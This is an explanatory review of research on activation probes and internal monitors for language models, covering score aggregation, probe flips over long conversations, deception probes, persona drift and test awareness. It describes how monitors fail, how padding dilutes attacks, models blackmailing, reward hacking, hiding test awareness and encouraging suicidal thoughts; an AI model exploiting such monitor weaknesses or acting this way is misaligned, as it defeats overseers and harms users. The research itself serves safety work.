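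This measure does not compare forbidding a word with mentioning it. Language models tend to reuse recent words, so "do not mention the Eiffel Tower" could make "Eiffel" more likely for a while just because it is in the prompt. Mann and colleagues also report that rebound grows with longer distractions, which is hard to reconcile with a measure that must average zero after the longest distractions. Several of their models, such as GPT-2 Small, were not trained to follow instructions, so they may not have obeyed this one.

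The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One finds that a forbidden concept is usually no more active than a requested one, and the other finds that a forbidden word is more likely soon after the instruction than much later. Both results could hold without a true rebound, which would require the prohibition itself to make the concept more active than an ordinary mention does.

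If a developer tells the accounts assistant never to divert money, the instruction may make the concept of theft more active in the model. A monitor could then react to the instruction alone, so its developers should measure false alarms using the same instructions the model will have when deployed.

### Do models reject their own thoughts?

An ego-dystonic thought is one that a person experiences as contrary to their values. Some J-lens readings look similar because they seem to include a judgement on what the model is doing. To see where these judgements come from, the researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with its *base model*, the version before it was trained as an assistant.

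When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often became active just before it spoke. This did not happen when it spoke as Claude, and the words never ranked highly in the base model. The characters included a demon, a parent and a poet, so the words probably mark a departure from the model's usual character, whether or not the role is objectionable. A monitor could use them as evidence that a harmful plan belongs to a story, although a model can misjudge whether a situation is fictional.

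Another experiment comes closer to ego-dystonicity. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer themselves, using the option it had rejected. "BUT" became strongly active, much more than when they started the answer with a factual error or a choice that contradicted someone else's preferences.

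The apparent objection had little effect on what the model wrote. In 88% of cases it then argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the comparison cases, it argued for the incorrect answer only 3% of the time. So a sign of internal conflict is poor evidence that a model will hold back. The Australian survey of aggressive thoughts supports similar caution about people.

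The most striking example involves failed suppression. The researchers told the model not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept usually became active anyway, and so did words that seemed to register the failure:

| Words active under "don't think about X" | Sonnet 4.5 | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 93% of trials | 17% of trials |
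| "damn" | 82% of trials | 30% of trials |

Neither kind of word appeared when the researchers told the models to think about the concept. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the J-lens research. In their commentary, they see a possible parallel with how people monitor their own errors.

But the words may be a response to the instruction, which itself suggests that failure is likely. The researchers acknowledge they have not ruled this out. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were few successes to compare with the failures. A better test would remove the concept's direction while keeping the instruction. If "damn" disappeared as well, it would probably be a response to the failure.

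Even then, the resemblance to an ego-dystonic thought would be limited. A new mother who pictures hurting her baby is horrified by the content of the thought. The Golden Gate Bridge isn't horrifying, so at most the model detected that it had failed to follow an instruction. Intrusive thoughts also come to people unprompted, whereas Dehaene and Naccache point out that a transformer has no spontaneous activity and computes only in response to text.

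The differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its base model suggest that these signals come largely from the training that turned it into an assistant. An internal word of disapproval, like a written one, may therefore just be part of the character the model has learned to play. The signals may still be useful, because such training can also change what a model does.

In the blackmail test, the words whose removal changed the model's behaviour were about whether the situation was real. Someone who doesn't steal because they suspect a hidden camera has not rejected stealing. The model's ethical reasoning in most of the altered runs is better evidence that it rejected blackmail, and unlike "fictional" or "damn", that reasoning came with a refusal.

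## How should a monitor weigh a brief spike against a sustained signal?

A probe can score every token in a conversation, and the scores often vary widely from one token to the next. The word "embezzle" in a dull email might produce a single high score, while a long discussion of fraud might produce moderate scores throughout. A monitor has to combine these scores into one verdict on the conversation, and the rule it uses affects whether a brief spike or a sustained signal counts for more.

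### From token scores to one verdict

Suppose a conversation has *T* tokens, with scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*_T. The two simplest rules are

mean = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_T) / *T*

maximum = the largest *s*_t

A *softmax-weighted mean* lies between the two. It gives each token a weight proportional to exp(*s*_t), so high scores count for much more than low ones:

softmax-weighted mean = Σ exp(*s*_t) *s*_t / Σ exp(*s*_t)

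These three rules ignore the order of the tokens, so it makes no difference whether the high scores come together or far apart. An *exponential moving average* (EMA) does depend on the order. It starts at zero and moves part of the way towards each new score:

*e*_t = α *s*_t + (1 − α) *e*_(t−1)

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α makes the average respond more slowly. The monitor can use the highest value that *e*_t reaches.

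A *rolling window* averages the latest *M* tokens and ignores the rest:

*r*_t = (*s*_t + *s*_(t−1) + … + *s*_(t−M+1)) / *M*

The monitor can use the highest window average. Under a *top-K* rule, it uses the mean of the *K* highest window averages instead.

Three invented texts show how much the choice matters. In Text A, which has 20 tokens, one token scores 8 and the rest score 0. Text B also has 20 tokens, but eight in a row score 3 and the rest score 0. Text C has the same run of eight among 2,000 tokens. The table uses windows of four tokens, and the high scores are not near the start or end of any text.

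| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 7.95 | 2.79 | 0.22 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| EMA, α = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Best window | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of the eight best windows | 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |

A has the highest maximum, while B and C tie for the highest best-window score. C has the lowest mean because its 1,992 zeros dilute the run of eight nonzero scores. The softmax-weighted mean is close to the maximum in the short texts but, like the plain mean, it falls sharply in the long one. With the EMA, a large α favours A and a small α favours B and C.

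None of these rankings is right in general, because either signal can have a harmless or a serious cause. A's spike might come from one alarming word in a harmless message, or from the moment an agent enters the wrong account number. B's run might come from a request for help with a crime, or from a paragraph in a crime report.

### Isolated technical terms

Spikes cause many false alarms when harmless and harmful conversations share a vocabulary. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes for detecting requests about chemical and biological weapons. Biologists use many of the same terms as someone who wants to make a weapon, and probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens tend to flag both. False alarms persisted even when the training data included plenty of harmless technical text.

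He and colleagues therefore changed how the probe learns. They averaged its scores over windows of 16 tokens, took the eight highest averages in each training conversation, and trained the probe on their mean. To do well, the probe has to give low scores to even the eight most suspicious windows of a harmless conversation. They also penalised uneven scores within harmless conversations, but not within harmful ones, where the evidence may appear in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

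The baseline was the window-based probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which gives the highest-scoring windows most of the weight in training. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new method raised the true-positive rate by 35.55% in relative terms, so if the baseline caught 50% of harmful conversations, the new method would catch about 68%. The AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, which again shows that it can be a poor measure of performance at a strict threshold.

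The improvement was much smaller elsewhere. He and colleagues also measured AUROC over only the false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. On chemistry conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, this measure rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, and results typically varied by one to three points between training runs. On more general high-stakes conversations, the gain over the same baseline was about one point or less.

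The method also may not work by making separate pieces of evidence agree. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises 16 windows, twice as many as the top-K rule uses. The rule also applies only in training; on live text, the probe smooths the window averages with an exponential moving average. The result is therefore better evidence for training on several windows than for using top-K to reach a verdict.

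He and colleagues report that their probe still has trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms, which can produce the same steady pattern as malicious planning. An attacker could also try to break up the pattern by surrounding a harmful request with harmless text.

### A short attack in a long document

Padding is a particular problem for models that accept very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on harmful cybersecurity requests placed before, after or among large amounts of code. They also tested the probes on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

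| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe's scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| EMA of a linear probe's scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention weights | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first rule fails for the same reason that the mean of text C is so low. An attention-weighted mean is much like the softmax-weighted mean, except that the probe learns the weights separately from the scores. It also fails on long texts, when a great many tokens with small weights outweigh a few with large ones.

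*MultiMax* avoids this dilution by adding up the highest token score from each of several scoring functions. But a longer text gives each function more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose every harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. A harmless text of 10,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

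Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for further experiments that takes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest mean. Another remedy was to train an attention probe on long texts. That probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much.

The chosen probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. A multi-turn attack may begin with ordinary questions and become malicious only gradually, so it may not contain any short passage with a very high score. The EMA probe missed 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11.5% for the chosen probe.

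Some of the misses are deliberate, because Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when they set the threshold. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model gave a lower overall error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

The chosen probe's rule works better in some settings than in others. He et al. trained a version of it on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on harmful and harmless biology conversations. On their measure for low false-positive rates, it scored 19.6%, compared with 68.3% for their own method. A rule that can detect a short attack in a lot of code may work poorly when harmless conversations contain many suspicious terms.

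### Following a score while a model reasons

The order of high and low scores may contain information that a single verdict omits. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested this on seven open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning and the answer differed in whether they were harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers trained probes to predict from the prompt and the reasoning whether the final answer would be harmful.

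A probe that read only the latest token was unstable. Its estimated probability of harm changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Its mean AUROC was 0.720, compared with 0.913 for a probe that averaged over the tokens and 0.925 for one that used maximums.

The probe in this study converts each activation into a list of features, keeps the highest value each feature has reached so far, and combines these values into a score. Unlike a running maximum of the scores, this score can fall as well as rise, because some features can count as evidence against harm. Its path over time is called a *probe trajectory*.

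On average, the trajectories for harmful and safe answers began to separate when the model finished reading the prompt and started to reason. The score dropped clearly before a safe answer. This resembles a passing representation, since the model represents the harmful request and the signal then fades as it prepares a safe answer.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on features of each trajectory, such as its average, its trend, its variability and how long it stayed high. Where the original probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average.

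In some of these cases, the original probe was worse than chance. On one dataset, its AUROC for Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, was 0.307, so reversing its scores would have given 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802 with the original training data and 0.933 with training data from the new dataset. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how to interpret a misleading score rather than from the shape of the trajectory. On the same dataset, the original probe for Qwen3-4B reached 0.875, and the trajectory classifier did not improve on that without new training data.

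Trajectories would be most useful when the written reasoning is misleading. In those cases, the original probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of harmful answers at a false-positive rate of 5%. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the samples were too small to establish a real difference.

### Features averaged over a turn

Researchers can also average the activations themselves before looking for concepts in them. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a dictionary of features and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. If 50 features are active at each token, a 1,000-token turn produces 50,000 feature readings, many of which concern grammar or exact wording.

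Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment with *turn-averaged* sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens in each turn and trained the autoencoder on these averages, so each turn produced one short list of features. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features at individual tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

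A language model then judged both kinds of feature. It chose the turn-averaged features as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to identify a turn from a set of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often include specific words from the text. These results are preliminary.

Averaging over a turn suits broad characteristics better than brief events. With a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives exactly the same result as averaging the token scores:

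*w*·(average of *x*_t) + *b* = average of (*w*·*x*_t + *b*)

So the dilution in text C would occur here too. A sparse autoencoder is not linear, but it starts from the same average, so it could easily miss a harmful decision that takes up only a few tokens of a long turn.

### What a sustained signal can show

A sustained signal is less likely than a spike to come from a single odd word, but it may show only that the conversation has stayed on one subject. If the accounts assistant summarises a fraud-prevention manual, a theft probe might score high for 3,000 tokens. If the assistant later changes one digit in a supplier's account number, the score might rise for only five tokens, even though this signal is more important.

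Most of the probes in these studies also learn to detect something other than the model's goals. Kramár et al. monitor only what users send, so their probe produces its result before the model has done anything. He et al. label whole conversations as harmful or harmless, while Chrabąszcz et al. label the upcoming answer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that the Google and Anthropic monitoring systems it compares both address misuse by people rather than misalignment in the model itself.

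A probe can instead target the model's own conduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Probes for this signal come closer to what a developer wants to know about a misaligned model. But a model might cheat throughout one long task because that task makes cheating easy, and never look for ways to cheat on other tasks.

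More tokens from the same conversation do not solve this problem, because the state–trait model treats them all as one occasion. If the accounts assistant moved on to an unrelated task and the theft signal returned as soon as an unguarded payment appeared, that would be stronger evidence of a stable goal. Even then, the model might be drawing on earlier text in the conversation, so the pattern would have to return in new conversations.

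### How many alarms are true?

However a monitor combines its scores, false alarms can still far outnumber true ones when harmful conversations are rare. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor detects, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is

P(harmful | alarm) = *d* *p* / (*d* *p* + *f* (1 − *p*))

If a monitor detects 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then a million conversations produce 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 0.8% of alarms are true. Suicidal thoughts similarly have lower predictive value because suicide is rare.

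| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Detection rises from 80% to 100% | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 7.4% |
| One conversation in 100 is harmful | 44.7% |

A higher detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct, while a lower false-positive rate raises it a lot. Better detection is still valuable because the monitor misses fewer harmful conversations.

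The last row helps explain why companies check alarms in stages. The second stage checks only conversations that the first has flagged, and these are much more likely to be harmful than ordinary traffic. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep 64 of the 80 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about 39% of the remaining alarms would be true. In practice, the result would probably be worse, because a technical conversation that triggers a false alarm in one monitor may well trigger one in another.

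The error rates in this example are realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic that adds an instruction after each response for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation, rather than using a probe. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count any harm that both missed.

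The same arithmetic is much harder to apply to stable goals. Harmful users are spread across many conversations, so a company can estimate how common they are. But a goal in the weights may affect all of a model's conversations, so ten alarms about that model are not ten independent cases. A developer with only one model to judge also has no comparable base rate for such goals.

### How companies use internal monitors

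A company can use different rules for different purposes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software for running probes on live traffic. In one example configuration, one probe reads the last token of the prompt and can stop the response, while a second reads the tokens as the model writes them and only reports what it finds. The second probe can therefore wait for more evidence without delaying the user.

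OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes read every token the model generates and pass on worrying signals. A brief spike can therefore trigger a closer look even if it is far too weak to justify shutting down an agent.

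Anthropic wants better internal monitors because models may increasingly work through problems without writing their reasoning down, which would make it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their text (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

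Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction accurate. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers used other methods to check their findings.

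## Does a probe keep its meaning when the context changes?

A monitor that combines scores from a long conversation relies on a given score meaning the same thing throughout. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction separating true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation could rank them the wrong way round a few turns later.

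### How a reading can flip

The researchers worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and made "yes" the correct answer to half of them. They added "Yes" and "No" separately to each question and recorded the model's activation at the answer. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not choose.

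Next, they trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones, using general questions with no conversation before them. If φ is the probe's score for an answer *a* to a question *q*, then

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, true *a*) − φ(*q*, false *a*)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe is mostly ranking the answers backwards.

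In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and the conversation then included two deliberately wrong answers. By the end, the margin was negative. The same happened with a direction for ethical and unethical answers. Gemma's behaviour changed too, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

So the probe may have learned to recognise the answer the model is supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled them by what was actually true, and used the retrained probe in later experiments.

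They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The table shows how accurately Gemma answered questions before and after each replay.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
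|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Being a language model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's readings followed a similar pattern. The margin held up fairly well for general facts but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, despite the improved training. The right answers to questions about consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the cleaner test.

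A conversation Gemma produced itself had much the same effect as the replayed one. The flips were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4B version, which may make less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the other tests.

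### A changed role or a changed belief?

The readings can change within a conversation, whereas one would expect the new readings to last if Gemma had come to believe in chakras. When the researchers wrote a debate in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side that was speaking. In another test, they ended the chakras conversation with the model criticising its own answers. That single exchange reversed much of the margin's earlier fall, although the margin did not become positive again.

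Stories had much less effect than conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them a little more. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. This explanation fits the evidence well, though they have not found the mechanism.

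If they are right, a probe for harmful intent might give different readings for the same plan depending on which character the model is playing. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers tested ethics only on opposite day and without the improved training. They also used few conversations, and because they supplied each answer before reading the activation, the readings cannot show what caused the model to prefer one answer.

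A separate steering experiment used activations from just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, pushing along a certain direction made Gemma more likely to answer yes. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no to questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may have the opposite effect in another.

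### What a linear probe can establish

A model may still have the information when a probe's reading flips. Lee and Kondor consider two models that give identical outputs but store information in different coordinates. They prove that, under certain conditions, the final-layer activations differ only by an affine map, which can rotate, stretch or shift them. Any linear probe on one model then has a linear counterpart on the other that gives exactly the same scores, though its weights may be quite different.

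Their proof compares different models rather than different contexts, but it suggests a way to think about Gemma. Suppose a role reverses activations along the probe's direction, so that *w*·*x* becomes −*w*·*x*. The original probe would then rank the answers in reverse order, while a probe with weights −*w* would rank them correctly. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available in the contexts where researchers tested it, but not that the same weights will work in other contexts.

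In principle, a quadratic probe, which is slightly more complex than a linear one, could correct for the role. Let *t* be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let *r* be 1 in the model's normal role and −1 in a role that reverses the probe's reading. Suppose one number in the activation equals *t* × *r* and another equals *r*. A quadratic probe can multiply them to get *t*, because *r*² = 1. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the two numbers, and no weighted sum classifies all four combinations of *t* and *r* correctly.

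Lee and Kondor show that polynomial probes are the only extensions of linear ones that are preserved under any affine change of coordinates while remaining limited in size. On one grammatical task, a simple quadratic probe raised AUROC by 17 to 20 percentage points. The benefit seems less reliable for lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared seven types of probe and found that the more expressive ones only sometimes beat linear probes. The choice of training data made a substantial difference.

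### Deception probes on new kinds of data

*Liars' Bench*, a set of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, showed that existing deception probes can fail on lies unlike those in their training data, and later studies help explain why.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for three properties on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the AUROC of the best of five probes in each test, so a probe chosen in advance might do worse.

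| Property | Data like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar), 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The deception results on AI Liar and Roleplaying are very different. In the training data, the model stated the same true fact after being told that it was an honest or a deceptive assistant. AI Liar is similar in that the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the situation differs. In Roleplaying, the answer changes within the same situation. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise a situation that calls for deception rather than a deceptive answer. Model size could also matter, since an earlier probe on a 70B model reached 0.964 on Roleplaying.

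von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the situation from the answer more directly. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant consistently said.

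They first tested each answer with the instructions that had produced it. A probe could score well just by detecting whether the model had been told to play a character. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character instructions, which removed that clue. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Same instructions | Compliance test |
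|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column tests whether a probe confuses lying with breaking a rule. The model has to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception was a probe whose direction was already reversed.

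Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on data that included cases where the model was told to answer wrongly, so obeying meant giving a false answer. This resembles the opposite-day training that failed to protect Gemma's readings in long conversations, and they tested only single questions. They also found signs of other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for confounding factors, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers had the same instructions.

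Their definition of a lie suits a monitor that protects users from false claims. It works less well for detecting a disposition to deceive, because a model that has agreed to play a flat-earther is not trying to mislead anyone.

### Do these probes react to the subject of deception?

A useful deception probe should not flag a model's honest lecture on fraud. The tests by von Klinski and colleagues and by Bajwa and Poesio do not show whether existing probes would flag one, because they compare honest answers with deceptive ones, not with honest text about deception. Some of the results are concerning, though, because a probe that loses accuracy when both answers follow the same instructions was probably reacting to the instructions, and a lecture on fraud might contain similar language.

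Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, offer a way to check whether a reading depends on meaning or just on vocabulary. They paired harmful stereotypes with their negations, so that most of the words were the same, and added "Yes" or "No" to each statement. One of their measures is

contradiction = *p*(safe, yes) × *p*(harmful, yes) + *p*(safe, no) × *p*(harmful, no)

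where each *p* is the probe's estimate that the combination is true. If the probe gives 0.92 to the safe statement with "yes" and 0.14 to the harmful one, and the values for "no" are 0.08 and 0.86, the contradiction is about 0.20. If it gives 0.85 and 0.88 with "yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "no", the contradiction is about 0.77, because it accepts both a statement and its opposite.

As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt" in tests of 16 models. This made the readings less consistent in the models that had separated harmful statements from safe ones, which suggests that those readings depended on the negation. It did not have this effect in the other models. The probes used a method that finds directions without labels. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, that method often misjudged even general facts after a long conversation, so probes that are consistent on short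 statements may not stay consistent in long conversations.

### One kind of deception or several?

If models represented all deception in the same way, a probe trained on one kind should detect the others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

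The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on the second kind had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it mostly ranked them backwards.

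A probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on every one, so a shared direction does exist. However, the researchers needed examples of each kind to find it, and the probe could still fail on a new kind.

To explain when probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their weights. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, treats every number in the activation equally, although some vary far more than others. A better measure takes this into account:

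similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two probes, and Σ describes how the activations vary in the test data. Suppose *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3), where the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. The adjusted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because both probes' outputs depend mostly on the first activation.

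The adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But calculating it requires a probe trained on each kind of data, so a developer can use it to explain a failure to transfer but not to predict one on a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

Natarajan and colleagues also found a mixture of shared and specific signals. They trained probes for 16 types of deception, and the matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in only half of the cases. For some types, many different probes did well.

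*Telling FIBS* makes the best case for training probes on a wider range of data. It trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of data, mostly conversations in which the text itself reveals the lie. It then tested two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal, where one told the truth and the other lied. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Previous researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting.

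To reduce the effect of context, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". If the context raises both scores by 5, the difference stays the same. Taking the difference does not prevent a reversal, though. Lampinen and colleagues' margin is also a difference between two answers, and it changed sign. General questions caused false alarms in long programming tasks, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

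### When the model's character drifts

If a probe's readings depend on the model's role, interpreting them requires knowing how stable that role is. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, called the Assistant Axis, measures how close the model is to its default character.

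The researchers had another AI play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default character when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged the simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

The drift depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. The drift was also easy to reverse. After Qwen had spent several turns playing a broker of inside information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its default range. It then refused half the time when the user asked how to obtain a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

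Models also answered a harmful question more often the further their previous reply, the first in the conversation, had drifted from their default character, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone is a limited guide to harmfulness, because a model playing an angel was about as far from its default as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis:

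*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum position along that axis. If τ is 5, the formula moves an activation at position 2 up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Applying the formula to several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked for a dangerous character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

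The experiments used simulated users and open models that did not reason before answering, so drift may look different in current commercial models. Still, the results suggest that a test for a stable goal should vary the model's character as well as its task. Suppose a theft probe scores high when the accounts assistant comforts a distressed employee, but not when it checks invoices. Researchers could replay the first conversation with the minimum in place. If the score dropped, it probably depended on the character. The tendency could still be dangerous, since ordinary users can bring out that character without trying.

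### How often do models recognise a test?

A test is also a context that may affect both a model's behaviour and a probe's readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders, their tool for translating activations into text, to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. Activations rebuilt from that text captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, included a source that does not appear in the passage. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur at several tokens.

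For each transcript, the researchers translated activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses into written descriptions. They counted the model as aware of a test if this awareness appeared in at least one description. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

| Setting | Share flagged as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
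| A test of destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| Internal programming sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

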